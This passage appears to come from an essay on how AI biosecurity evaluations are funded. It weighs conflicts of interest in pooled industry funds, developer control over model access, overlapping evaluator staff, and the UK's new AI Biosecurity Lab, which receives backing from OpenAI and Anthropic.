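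A joint fund makes an evaluator less dependent on any one company. In its 2024 funding call, the AI Safety Fund said that it was independent of its funders and would not disqualify applicants for being critical of them. The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, managed the fund at first. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, took over direct management. Apollo was one of the 11 groups that received grants in the later round. It has a rule against taking miscellaneous grants from companies it evaluates, but the rule evidently does not exclude money that those companies have pooled.

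Pooled funding guards mainly against one company's wish to look better than its rivals, and less against interests that all the companies share. If a trial showed that current models greatly help novices, every member of the Forum might need stronger safeguards, and none would benefit commercially. Sentinel Bio's involvement in the Active Site trial was useful because a pandemic-prevention charity has little reason to want the danger understated.

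Open Philanthropy supported FutureHouse, SecureBio and RAND, so its view of which risks matter may have influenced much of the field. Organisations that work on biological risk also have a reason to find it important, since their funding depends on others believing that it is. These interests could bias findings in the opposite direction from a developer's. Neither bias easily explains the published results. The AI Safety Fund supported a test on which models outscored virologists, while the Forum, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation paid for a trial that found no significant advantage for novices.

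RAND, Los Alamos and Active Site all relied on developers for access to models, and a developer can prevent a study it does not fund by refusing access. The group of available specialists is also small. Of the 45 researchers who wrote plans for RAND, 27 worked for RAND and 18 for Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that also wrote tasks for OpenAI's trial. Two of the eight people who graded the plans worked for RAND and two were affiliated with Gryphon.

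A study's design can limit what a funder or a friendly evaluator could change. Active Site's study had advance registration, independent random assignment, blinded testing and public analysis code, which protect its result whoever pays. Outsiders can check much less in most developers' own trials.

METR's account suggests that government institutes could run large trials instead of relying on pooled company money. With public funding, the tested company would no longer pay for the trial directly, but governments also depend on developers for models and technical help. In October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced a new British research body with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies will contribute computing power, credits for using their models, access and technical support.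 The laboratory will first work on improving defences against outbreaks, not on testing the companies' models, so the conflict of interest is less direct than it would be at AISI. But OpenAI and Anthropic, whose products contribute to the risk it studies, will provide up to two-thirds of its initial backing.
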